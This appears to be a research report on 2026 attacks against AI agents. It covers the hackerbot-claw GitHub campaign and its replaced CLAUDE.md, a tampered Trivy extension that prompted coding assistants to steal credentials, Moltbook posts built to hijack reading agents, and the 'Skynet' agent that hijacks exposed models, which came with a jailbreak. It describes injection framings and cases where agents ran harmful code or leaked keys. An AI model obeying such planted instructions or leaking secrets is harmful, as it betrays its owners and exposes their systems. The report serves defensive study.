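Agents can also change each other's abilities without malice. With some prompting, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. Over about an hour of messages, they designed a way to coordinate and turned it into a new skill. Blocking everything that agents learn from each other would have stopped the constitution from spreading, but it would also have blocked Doug's lesson and his warning.

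### Human attackers and no rates

People began all the attacks in the study. OpenClaw agents can act on their own through heartbeats and scheduled tasks, but these agents seldom did so unless a person told them to, and scheduled tasks often failed until a software upgrade on 10 February. As a result, attacks through HEARTBEAT.md went largely untested. The file is an obvious place to plant an instruction, because OpenClaw loads it on every turn and regularly wakes the agent to act on it. One outsider got Ash to set up a script that kept updating the file with a timestamp, but the study describes no harmful instruction planted there.

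Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each. They did not try to measure how often attacks succeed, and they did not record every failure. Several researchers had tried to pose as Ash's owner before one got through. In Taglicht's results, the agent refused about half the time, but this isn't a reliable attack success rate because it comes from one attacker who kept changing the wording for one agent.

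An AI agent could have carried out either takeover. It could have used a Discord account to change its display name and open a private channel, or a GitHub account to propose a constitution and rewrite it later.

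## The hackerbot-claw campaign against Claude Code and GitHub repositories

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw tried to take over Claude Code, the AI agent used by a software project, by replacing the agent's instruction file. The account called itself an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". Claude Code recognised the planted instructions and refused to follow them. The account also attacked at least six other code repositories by exploiting ordinary configuration mistakes, and several of those attacks worked.

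### Seven repositories

Public projects on GitHub usually accept changes from strangers. A contributor makes a copy of the repository, called a fork, edits it and opens a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge the edits. Many projects run automated jobs, which GitHub calls workflows, on each pull request, for instance to test the code or tidy its formatting. Workflows run on a temporary machine called a runner.

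GitHub normally withholds a project's credentials from workflows that a stranger's fork triggers. But the pull_request_target setting runs the workflow with the project's permissions. If the workflow then executes anything the stranger wrote, that code runs with the project's credentials, a mistake known as a "Pwn Request". A similar mistake is to paste a stranger's text, such as a file name, into a command line, where the runner may execute part of it.

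Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, dates the campaign from 21 February to 2 March. He is a co-founder of StepSecurity, which sells protection for GitHub workflows. Most of the attacks happened in a much shorter period. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for Pillar Security, found that the account spent 21 and 22 February setting up its profile page and first forked a target on 27 February. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* dates the campaign from early on 27 February to the evening of 28 February, about 37 hours. Sharma's end date is later because it includes one more attempt, on the RustPython project.

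| Repository | Method | Outcome according to Sharma | Outcome according to Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| avelino/awesome-go | Code added to a quality check | Code ran, token stolen | Code ran, token stolen |
| project-akri/akri | Line added to a script | Code ran | Code ran |
| aquasecurity/trivy | Altered set-up step | Full takeover | Full takeover |
| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | Command hidden in a branch name | Code probably ran | Unconfirmed |
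| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | Commands hidden in file names | Code probably ran | Unconfirmed |
| RustPython/RustPython | Command hidden in a branch name | Partial execution | Not covered |
| ambient-code/platform | Replaced CLAUDE.md | Refused | Refused |

Sharma gives three different counts of successes in one article: at least four of seven targets, at least six, and five of seven. The five include three certain cases and two probable ones. Adding RustPython would make six, although the planted command there failed before it could download anything. He doesn't explain the count of four. Cohen counts only three in a summary of the campaign, which is the safest figure because the evidence for Sharma's two probable cases is largely unexplained delays. In Microsoft's workflow, for example, a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes.

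All six conventional attacks exploited the project's automation, and none required the victim to use AI. DataDog's maintainers had fixed their workflow within hours.

### How autonomous the attacker was

The claim that hackerbot-claw was an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the account's own profile. The profile also asked for cryptocurrency donations, so the account's owner had a motive to make the agent sound impressive. According to Cohen, nobody donated. BoostSecurity reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, the program that ran the agents in the Agents of Chaos study, but doesn't give its evidence.

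The speed of the attacks shows that at least part of the work was automated. Cohen found that the attacker made the first change to one fork 11 seconds after creating it, though an ordinary script with prepared changes could be just as fast. The attack on awesome-go is better evidence of an attacker that adapts. A first pull request showed that the attacker's code would run, and eleven minutes later a second one added a step that stole the project's access token. A language model could have decided to add that step, but so could a person watching the results.

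Other traces point to a person. Somebody manually started the profile page's update workflow 10 times, in four sessions, at hours that would suit someone living in the Americas. Shortly after the attack on Trivy, the account's profile updates also dropped from every 30 minutes to every five hours, which Cohen interprets as an attempt to attract less attention. He concludes that a human operator chose the targets and attack types, while a language model wrote the payloads and opened the pull requests. Yet in his summary he calls it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the summary refers only to the individual steps of each attack.

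InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* calls the attempt on Claude Code the first documented attack by one AI on another. The target was certainly an AI agent, but a person most likely ordered the attack and used an AI agent to carry it out.

### The replaced CLAUDE.md

The ambient-code/platform project used Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, to review pull requests automatically. Its workflow downloaded the contributor's version of the repository and told Claude to read CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, first. When hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that changed this file, the workflow loaded the attacker's version as trusted context.

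In the first pull request, on 28 February, the attacker replaced 109 lines of project documentation with instructions to Claude, written in a friendly, casual tone. Claude was supposed to add a note to the project's front page saying the injection had worked, commit and push the change, and post a comment approving the pull request. The attacker also left a comment asking Claude for a thorough review, and this comment triggered a second workflow.

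Claude instead began its review by warning that the file contained a prompt injection attack, and said it had not followed the instructions. Twelve minutes later, according to Cohen, the attacker tried a subtler version that presented the instructions as the project's normal review policy. Claude refused again, quoted the injected text, listed the documentation that the change would destroy and advised the maintainers not to merge it. Sharma found in the workflow's records that this second review took 89 seconds, used 14 tool calls and cost $0.39.

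Claude had an advantage in these reviews because it was asked to examine a list of changes that included the replacement of CLAUDE.md. In the second review, it identified the loaded file as the malicious version after reading that list. It would not have such a list in later sessions of ordinary work, and it warned in its first review that it might obey the file in those sessions if a maintainer merged it. It recommended that the project require a maintainer's approval for any change to CLAUDE.md.

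The instructions were also easy to spot, because pushing a vandalised front page has nothing to do with reviewing code. The model refused both blunt attempts, which shows that it could catch this kind of attack, but two attempts are far too few to estimate an attack success rate.

The project's configuration would have left it badly exposed if Claude had complied. Its workflow combined pull_request_target with permission to change the repository, and it let any GitHub user start a review. The software logged a security warning about allowing any user to do this, but continued running. Sharma points out that none of Anthropic's published examples use this combination and that Anthropic's security documentation warns against opening the reviewer to everyone.

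As a second layer of defence, the workflow let Claude run only four commands: viewing a pull request, viewing its changes, commenting on it and listing issues. Claude could not write files or push commits, whatever the instruction file contained. Sharma credits this restriction with limiting the possible damage, though the attack never tested it because Claude refused first.

Even with the restriction, a hijacked Claude could have posted the false approval the attacker asked for, because it needed to be able to comment to do its job. A maintainer who trusted the automated review might then have merged the new CLAUDE.md, which would also have reached agents on developers' own machines, where they had far more tools. The project later disabled the workflow.

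### The Trivy takeover

The worst damage came from an ordinary stolen credential. Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and thousands of organisations run it automatically. Cohen found that one of Trivy's workflows loaded a set-up step from the contributor's files, so an attacker could rewrite that step in a pull request and have it run. A comment in the workflow wrongly stated that it never executed code from a pull request.

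The workflow also had access to a token that worked across Aqua's repositories. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* found the same token in at least 33 of the company's workflows. The attacker used the token to deface Trivy's front page, delete years of releases, and rename the repository and make it private, leaving an empty one in its place. Cohen counts 97 deleted releases, while InfoQ gives 178. Downloads from GitHub stopped working. In *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, Robert describes finding the empty repository after a routine installation failed on his home network.

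It is less clear that hackerbot-claw stole the token. Sharma describes a theft through the account's pull request on 28 February, followed 19 minutes later by the defacement. Cohen fits the whole takeover into 45 minutes. But a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer drew up from GitHub's audit logs, which Robert reproduces, starts a day earlier:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | Another account opens a pull request that sets off the vulnerable workflow |
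| 27 February, 12:01 | Unauthorised use of the token begins |
| 28 February, 03:17 | hackerbot-claw opens its pull request |
| 1 March, 00:14 | A script starts deleting the releases |
| 1 March, 00:27 | The attacker renames the repository |

The other account was called MegaGame10418. BoostSecurity recovered its payload, a script that copied secrets out of the runner's memory, and concluded that the script most likely captured the token. The script ran about five hours before hackerbot-claw's first recorded attack on any project. The Trivy maintainer believes the same attacker was probably behind both accounts.

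The audit logs are stronger evidence than the two earlier accounts, which Sharma and Cohen reconstructed largely from public traces. But the logs survive only second-hand because the original GitHub discussion is gone. BoostSecurity says the attacker deleted it in March using Aqua's service account. If the log times are right, someone stole the token with a conventional script before the supposed AI agent became active, and hackerbot-claw's later activity mainly showed that the token worked.

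hackerbot-claw left a message in the repository claiming that it had revoked the token to protect the project. The logs contradict this as well, since someone used the token to delete the releases about 20 hours later. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own replacement of its credentials on 1 March was incomplete. An attacker used credentials that were still valid to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March.

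### An extension that instructed developers' assistants

The stolen token also gave the attacker access to the credentials for publishing Trivy's extension for VS Code, a popular code editor. The attacker used them to release two tampered versions, 1.8.12 and 1.8.13, on the OpenVSX marketplace. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* confirms that version 1.8.12 contained code meant to make AI coding agents on users' machines collect sensitive information and send it out. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) lists both versions as malicious.

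According to Cohen, whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five AI assistants invisibly in the background: Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro. It started each one in a mode that doesn't ask the user for permission. It then gave the assistant a prompt, about 2,000 words long in the first version, that presented the theft of passwords and keys as a compulsory legal investigation. The second version had a shorter prompt with a more specific plan, in which the assistant would write what it found into a report and upload it to a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account.

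That route would have been hard to notice, because developers' machines send data to GitHub all day. The campaign's other payloads contacted a server the attacker ran, and a filter that blocks unknown addresses would have stopped them.

The extension started the assistants itself and supplied the prompt in the user's place, whereas the attack on ambient-code used an untrusted document. The model could therefore judge the request only by its content. Cohen writes that assistants in these permissive modes carry out such tasks, but he doesn't report testing the prompt on any of the five. The modes remove the user's chance to object, but the model can still refuse, as Claude did in the ambient-code review.

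Nobody has documented a theft through the extension. Searches found no public repository with the name that version 1.8.13 was supposed to use, but they might not reveal thefts through version 1.8.12, whose prompt instructed the assistant to try every available channel, including email and Slack. According to Robert, the tampered versions were available for about 34 hours. He found no published figure for how many people installed them.

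### Coding agents that were fooled later

Researchers have since got past Claude Code's defences in similar settings. In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, the official package for running Claude Code in a GitHub workflow. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands so that commands could not access the workflow's credentials, but it had not isolated the tool that reads files. An attacker who could influence the agent through a comment or bug report could therefore make it read a credential from the running program.

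Microsoft's researchers confirmed this in a test workflow that any user could trigger. Their text presented the task as a routine compliance check, and Claude printed its API key in a form that GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials missed. The researchers reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking access to the sensitive files.

The finding makes the tool restrictions at ambient-code less reassuring. That workflow was also open to any user, and in February, before the fix, Claude could read files and post public comments there. A successful injection might have leaked a credential without running any forbidden command. The workflow combined untrusted input, access to secrets and external communication, a combination Microsoft advises against.

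Microsoft began this research after seeing attempted injections in public repositories. In one attempt, somebody submitted a fake feature request to a copy of a major documentation project, and the project's AI bot followed it. The bot added hidden malicious code to a page and opened a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the code would have stolen visitors' login tokens. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which wordings worked.

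In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, published a test of coding agents on a defensive task. Its researchers took a real Python library, added a harmful program disguised as part of a security checker, and added a note to the documentation recommending the checker. They then asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to test the library's security. Both agents ran the harmful program without asking the user. They were in modes where an automatic classifier approves commands it classifies as safe.

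The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the model that had refused hackerbot-claw twice. It also worked unchanged with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer Claude models noticed something odd, such as files that did not belong to the original library, but ran the program anyway. The institute says the attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no success rate. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented by publication.

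The results most likely differed because of how well the harmful action fitted the task. hackerbot-claw asked an agent reviewing code to vandalise a page, while the AI Now researchers got an agent testing security to run what looked like a security test. Another case the institute cites fits this explanation. The maintainer of a Java testing tool, angry at programmers who rely on AI, hid an instruction in it telling agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code caught the instruction, but some other agents did not. Where the text is placed seems to matter less, since a variant of the institute's attack that used CLAUDE.md also worked.

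The AI Now Institute concludes that better models cannot fix the problem, and it advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. This is easy for a reviewer like the one at ambient-code, which only had to read changes and comment on them, but much harder for an agent that tests software, because testing usually means running the software. The owner can still put such an agent on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. The institute warns that attackers sometimes break out of such isolation, though its demonstration only ran the program and did not attempt an escape.

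## Posts written to hijack other agents on Moltbook

hackerbot-claw had to find a badly configured project before Claude Code would read its instructions. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, agents fetch strangers' text themselves, on a timer. Within days, researchers had found hundreds of posts that tried to make the agents reading them do things their owners hadn't asked for. The published studies count many such attempts but don't confirm a single theft.

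### A forum that agents check every half hour

Moltbook looks like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes them as personal assistants and coding agents that visit the site in addition to their main work. An agent that reads a malicious post may therefore already have access to its owner's email, files or cryptocurrency. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

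An owner connects an agent by installing Moltbook's skill, which includes an instruction to add the site to the agent's heartbeat, OpenClaw's half-hourly check-in. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that at each check-in, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's website and follows it. The file contains suggestions to check private messages every time and the feed every few hours, along with commands for fetching the newest and most popular posts. Those posts enter the model's context alongside the owner's instructions.

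The security company Snyk (2026) warned about this design when it audited the skill in March. The skill exposes agents to strangers' posts and also makes them follow instruction files on a remote server, a weakness shared by Ash's constitution in the Agents of Chaos study. Anyone who controls Moltbook's server can change the instructions that every connected agent receives at its next check-in.

### From a bait post to a skill that moves money

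Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that tried to steal cryptocurrency from other agents. The account first complained in a post that its human abused it, and claimed to be sharing his private key for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, in revenge. Anyone with such a key can spend the owner's Ethereum, so Zenity suspects the attacker was targeting agents with cryptocurrency tools. The post drew agents to the account, and they also went through its other threads.

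Those threads contained prompt injections. One began with a tag that made the text after it look like critical instructions from the platform. The instructions were to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency, with confirmation turned off. A skill stays in place after the session ends, so the attacker could have benefited long after the thread had disappeared from the feed. Other attackers published ready-made malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, where Fortune (2026) reports that 14 fakes appeared within days.

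For the theft to work, an agent had to open the right thread, treat the text as an instruction and build the skill. It also needed a wallet and permission to sign transactions. Zenity Labs doesn't report any agent that did all this, and says it hasn't verified whether the attacks succeeded. It also doesn't know whether a person or an agent devised the scheme.

Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. One posted a detailed analysis, and another commented that the attack could spread like a worm. Such warnings are useful, but an agent that reads one has probably loaded the attack too, because both are in the same thread. Its model then has to give the warning more weight than the attack's instructions, even though both come from strangers.

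Zenity also found a milder trick, a post with text claiming from the start that it was popular. Agents upvoted it, which made the claim true, and a few commenters explained how the trick worked. An attacker can use votes gained this way to put a more harmful post in front of more agents.

### How many posts carried an attack

Two researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, began recording Moltbook's posts within days of its launch, using a tool called the Moltbook Observatory. Their paper, *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), analysed 19,802 posts from the first three days, nearly half of all posts at the time. It classified 506 of them, or 2.6%, as prompt injections.

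Riegler and Gautam name an account called thehackerman as the main attacker. It published 60 of the posts, nearly all identical, which asked agents only to upvote the post and follow a related account called Hackerclaw. Riegler and Gautam also found 28 comments containing ready-made commands for agents to run. An account named after Adolf Hitler wrote 17 of them. It told agents that any hesitation they felt was only their training, and gave them a command that would make them follow the account.

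In their abstract, Riegler and Gautam call manipulation between AIs "both effective and scalable". They counted posts, not the agents that obeyed them, so their data may show that the manipulation scales but don't show that it is effective.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in the Observatory's archive for the first nine days. Its detector searched for patterns typical of seven kinds of attack and found 15,915 cases. The paper reports this as about 4% of the content, but its totals give 3.3%.

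Zhang and colleagues labelled only 3.7% of these attacks as prompt injection, which is about 0.12% of all content. Riegler and Gautam found 2.6%, but much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies label attacks. Zhang and colleagues put 61.5% of the attacks in a separate class called API injection, a term that Riegler and Gautam use for text containing commands to Moltbook's programming interface. Riegler and Gautam counted thehackerman's posts, which contained such commands, as prompt injections. The two classes together make up about 2.1% of the content in the nine-day archive.

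| Study | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | Not explained | 506 prompt injections (2.6%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, 28 January–5 February | Pattern matching | 15,915 attacks of seven kinds (3.3%) |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | Language model, with expert review of malicious posts | 3,378 malicious posts (1.48%) |
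| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments, collection began in February | Keywords, adjusted after reading 500 items | 13,799 injections (10.07%) |

For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) had a language model sort the posts, and a security expert then reviewed those it had marked as malicious. This makes its figure the most carefully checked of the four, but it covers scams and other abuse as well as prompt injection. 10a Labs also reports that 18.28% of posts were harmful. Most of these were posts it considered manipulative, such as those using flattery or fear, and the reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category.

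A few busy accounts can change any of these figures. 10a Labs found that two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 1,884 injection posts in under four hours on 31 January, including 1,018 in a single minute. The 1,884 posts are nearly four times the total that Riegler and Gautam found in their sample. 10a Labs believes one person probably ran both accounts. Most of these posts don't seem to be among the 3,378 that 10a Labs counted as malicious, because the largest group of similar posts in that category made up only about 6% of it. The language model probably classified them as manipulative instead.

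*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) gives a much higher figure because it uses a broader definition of injection, which also covers embedded marketing and any text that assigns the reader a new identity. Keane, a master's student in Ireland, reports that the rate fell from 18.85% in a first sample to 10.07% in a larger one, and attributes the difference to a single busy account. But his first sample had 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, or 8.8%, so the rate rose slightly, from 8.8% to 10.07%.

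The security company Permiso studied what attackers on Moltbook wanted but did not count them. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*, it found agents telling others to delete their own accounts, promoting schemes to inflate cryptocurrency prices, claiming false authority and spreading jailbreaks. Permiso concluded that someone had instructed some of these agents to attack others. SecurityWeek mentions no confirmed victims.

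### What pattern matching gets wrong

Pattern matching can search half a million posts and comments with little computation, but it can't distinguish an instruction from a discussion of one, so it can produce many false matches. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched a vast collection of web pages for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 31,206 matches. After checking the context, they confirmed only 15,387. Many of the others came from tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

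Moltbook may well produce more false alarms than the ordinary web, because its agents often discussed security. A comment that quotes an attack to warn others contains the same phrases as the attack. Software trained to recognise injections makes similar mistakes. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) attributes 30% of one such detector's false alarms to ordinary technical instructions and 26% to discussions of security or platforms.

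The post that Zhang and colleagues give as an example of prompt injection is mainly a bug report. It describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code that exploits the flaw by sending 50 votes at once, which an agent could run to cheat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword searches may overcount or undercount. Their search for cryptocurrency terms, for instance, matched more than half of all posts, largely because one of the terms was "MOLT", which is part of the site's name.

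Pattern matching also misses attacks written in ordinary language. In Zenity's example, a complaint about an abusive owner drew agents to the injections but contained no command itself. A search for suspicious phrases might find the later threads but miss the complaint.

### A thousand visits to a harmless link

Zenity Labs then tested whether its own posts could make agents act. Its researchers chose a harmless action, opening a link to a page that recorded each visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

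The researchers first tested draft posts in a lab. They saved copies of Moltbook's feed, replaced one post with their own and gave the altered feed to test agents running GPT-5.2 and several Claude models. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that pushed for attention. They responded better to stories, open questions and posts about heartbeats or skills. The researchers therefore wrote about an invented plan for a "mesh" that would help agents coordinate.

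On the live site, spam pushed new posts out of view within minutes, and Moltbook suspended accounts that repeated a post. The researchers got around both by automatically generating many variations of their posts, publishing them from several accounts and upvoting them. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries. Other accounts also began publishing variations of the posts.

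The number of agents is less certain than the number of visits. Zenity Labs claims over 1,000 agents in its summary, but only "hundreds" in its conclusion. Counting IP addresses can't give an exact number, because one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one. Zenity also says it recorded only agents, but doesn't explain how it excluded people and web crawlers.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a post on Moltbook could make agents do something outside the site, because it comes from a server's records rather than from what agents wrote. It still doesn't amount to a hijack, since an owner who sends an agent to browse a forum can expect it to open links. Zenity argues that the same method could have delivered far more harmful instructions, but it didn't test this, and a model that opens a link may still refuse to send money. The main danger is that the link takes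 the agent to a page where the attacker can write anything, beyond the reach of Moltbook's moderators. Zenity had earlier shown that a prompt injection could install a lasting backdoor in OpenClaw.

### Why attempts are easier to count than hijacks

Verifying a hijack requires evidence from the victim's side, such as a log showing that an agent read a post and then carried out its instructions. Sharma had such records when he analysed Claude Code's response to hackerbot-claw. Researchers studying Moltbook mostly had only public posts, comments and votes. If an agent had sent money to an attacker, a public blockchain might have shown the payment, but not the reason for it.

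Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17% discussed the post as philosophy. Comments are a poor substitute for logs of what the agents did, because an agent can agree to something in a comment and never do it, or do it without commenting. About half of all comments on the site were exact duplicates of others, which suggests that many came from templates and did not respond to the post.

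Votes are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts, and concluded that the platform rewards attacks. But the top post had 730,718 upvotes, while their data contains only 27,269 agents. Someone had almost certainly inflated its score, perhaps through the voting flaw described in the bug report.

Khodayari and colleagues' tests suggest that most injections fail. They gave 13 models web pages containing real injections and asked for a summary. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was around 1% or less when the page kept its structure. The risk on Moltbook may be higher, because agents using the site's skill are instructed to interact with posts, not just summarise them. Even a low success rate could produce many victims if thousands of agents read the same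 post.

### The database that anyone could edit

The cloud security company Wiz found Moltbook's worst known security flaw, an exposed key that gave full read and write access to the site's database. An attacker could use it without persuading any agent. According to SecurityWeek, the database held about 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Moltbook's developer fixed the flaw quickly after Wiz reported it. SecurityWeek doesn't mention whether anyone had misused it by then.

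Anyone with an agent's token could have posted under its name. This would have been impersonation rather than a hijack, because the agent's instructions and memory would not have changed. But an attacker could have made a hijack easier by posting from an account that other agents already followed, or by using the database access to add instructions to popular posts. Being good at spotting suspicious strangers would have given a model little protection against either.

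### How much of this people wrote

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of nearly 90 each. This supports a common objection to the research, that people did much of what was attributed to agents.

People could easily post on Moltbook themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with the right key could publish under an agent's name. The title of Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* suggests that a researcher at the security company posed as an agent. An agent's owner could also dictate a post word for word, and Zenity found that an OpenClaw agent would publish it immediately. Some of the most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

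Even when agents wrote their own posts, they often followed a person's plan. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of accounts, such as numbered names or identical posts. Activity on the site also peaked during North American and European working hours, although agents can check in at any time. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says the worst accounts "were instructed to have this behaviour". He doesn't explain how he knows, but the repetitive posts from thehackerman look more like the output of a simple script than an agent's own idea.

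The objection rules out the most dramatic reading of Moltbook, that agents spontaneously turned on each other. It also weakens some of the reassuring evidence, because people may have written the warnings that seemed to come from alert agents. If a person wrote and published a malicious post directly, the attack was not strictly agent-on-agent, even though it targeted an agent.

The agents that read the posts are still at risk. 10a Labs argues that it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or an agent wrote the attack. This is right about the mechanism, since the model receives the same text either way. Zenity's lab tests support this, because the readers were certainly agents and their responses depended on how a post was written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that on a network like Moltbook one agent's output becomes another's input,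 so a person may need to write an instruction only once.

The objection lowers the estimate of possible victims. If a few thousand people ran most of the accounts, many accounts probably had no independent agent behind them that could read a post and be fooled. Zenity's count of visitors, whether hundreds or a little over a thousand, is a better guide to how many agents an attacker could reach in a week than the 1.5 million Moltbook advertised. Zenity considers its count a minimum, because most of its posts were visible for only a few minutes.

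## An attacking agent that takes over exposed AI services

The attackers on Moltbook needed other agents to obey their posts. An attacker who only wants a model to use has an easier target, because many people run models on servers that accept connections from anyone. In early 2026, the security firm SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Security people call the unauthorised use of someone else's model LLMjacking, a term the cloud security company Sysdig coined in May 2024. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack agent designed to find exposed models by itself and use them to plan further break-ins.

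### The instructions that reached Symantec's honeypot

Symantec set up a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. During the summer, the operators of an attack agent sent the honeypot the agent's full instructions, apparently expecting a real model to follow them. Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar wrote up the findings, which Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes in detail.

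The operators revealed this much because a model service usually keeps no memory between requests, as Zenity Labs found when it ran similar decoys. The software around the model therefore has to send the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the list of tools with each request.

The instructions describe a cycle in which the agent searches the internet for AI services that need no password or accept a stolen key, then uses the models it finds to direct attacks on other people's servers. These services include self-hosted models, hastily built test systems, MCP servers and AI gateways, which pass a company's requests on to paid model providers. Most use the same interface, modelled on OpenAI's, so a single scanner can find them. The agent breaks into the servers through common web software such as Django and Laravel, copies databases, collects credentials and installs cryptocurrency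 miners, which use the victim's processor to earn money for the attacker.

Some of the stolen credentials may give access to more AI services, and the cycle can then repeat. Symantec, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, describes a design "with each compromise capable of funding the next". The model's owner pays for the computing, while the operators stay anonymous and avoid the bans a provider would impose on their own accounts.

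The agent had about 74 tools. Its operators' "Skynet" mode instructed the model to use them without asking permission and to keep finding and infecting targets for up to 100,000 steps. Several press accounts call the whole agent Skynet. The operators also included a jailbreak in case a commercial model refused. Part of the jailbreak described reading passwords and keys as ordinary programming work. This form of persuasion also works on agents that hold secrets of their own.

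A day later, the honeypot received a request from a different address to decode a disguised command. The command was a script for installing a miner, apparently written for servers that handle video from security cameras. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* adds that the script would have hidden the miner and erased logs.

### What the figures count

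Symantec's figure of 100,000 steps is a limit that the operators wrote into the design. Arab48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) notes that nobody has shown the agent carrying out that many steps.

The honeypot also recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses between its set-up and the report's publication on 21 October. This total covers all outside requests, so it is not a count of Skynet attacks. Most were scans for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. Some scans are very simple. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a honeypot that kept receiving the question in the title. Whoever sent it was looking for models that would answer, and Stevens thinks they wanted to use the models, not necessarily to exploit them.

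TechRadar claims that the agent deployed miners, stole credentials and recruited new AI systems, though it notes that Symantec gave no number of attackers or victims. The honeypot can't support this claim, because it ran neither the agent's tools nor the miner script. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, which cites The Register, the researchers have no evidence that anyone has used the tool in real large-scale attacks. Symantec has therefore documented a working plan and an attempt to start it, but no successful theft.

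Comparable tools have had some success elsewhere. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported on an attacker whose agent had accidentally exposed its files and logs. The agent used the DeepSeek model to choose targets and launch attacks without human intervention. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that the attacker tried more than 460 targets, partly by hand, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

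Google later found a server with an agent that compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. The server also held data stolen from victims, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). Skynet's plan is therefore plausible, but Unit 42's result suggests that the number of tools or permitted steps is a poor basis for estimating the number of victims. Skynet would also depend on whatever model it found, which might be too weak for the work or refuse to do it.

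### Stolen computing and hijacked agents

An exposed model service gives the attacker only the model's replies. When the model writes a tool call, the attacker's own software carries it out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Skynet works this way, using the stolen model for planning and its own modules to scan and break into other victims' machines and mine cryptocurrency on them. If the model's owner also runs an agent, the attacker doesn't get that agent's instructions, memory or credentials. The owner loses computing time or money, but the attacker hasn't hijacked an agent.

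Symantec's evidence shows Skynet trying to steal computing, but TechRadar writes of a malicious agent "recruiting other agents", and Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* describes a botnet of agents under a leader. Punto Informatico is more accurate about the victims, whom it divides into the owners of exposed models, who pay the bill, and the owners of the servers that the agent steals from and infects. Neither group needs to have an agent.

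The Infobae figure of 175,000 servers needs the same care. About half of them could reportedly perform automated actions as well as produce text. But Ollama lets the caller supply the list of tools, so a server that supports tools may have none of its own for an intruder to misuse.

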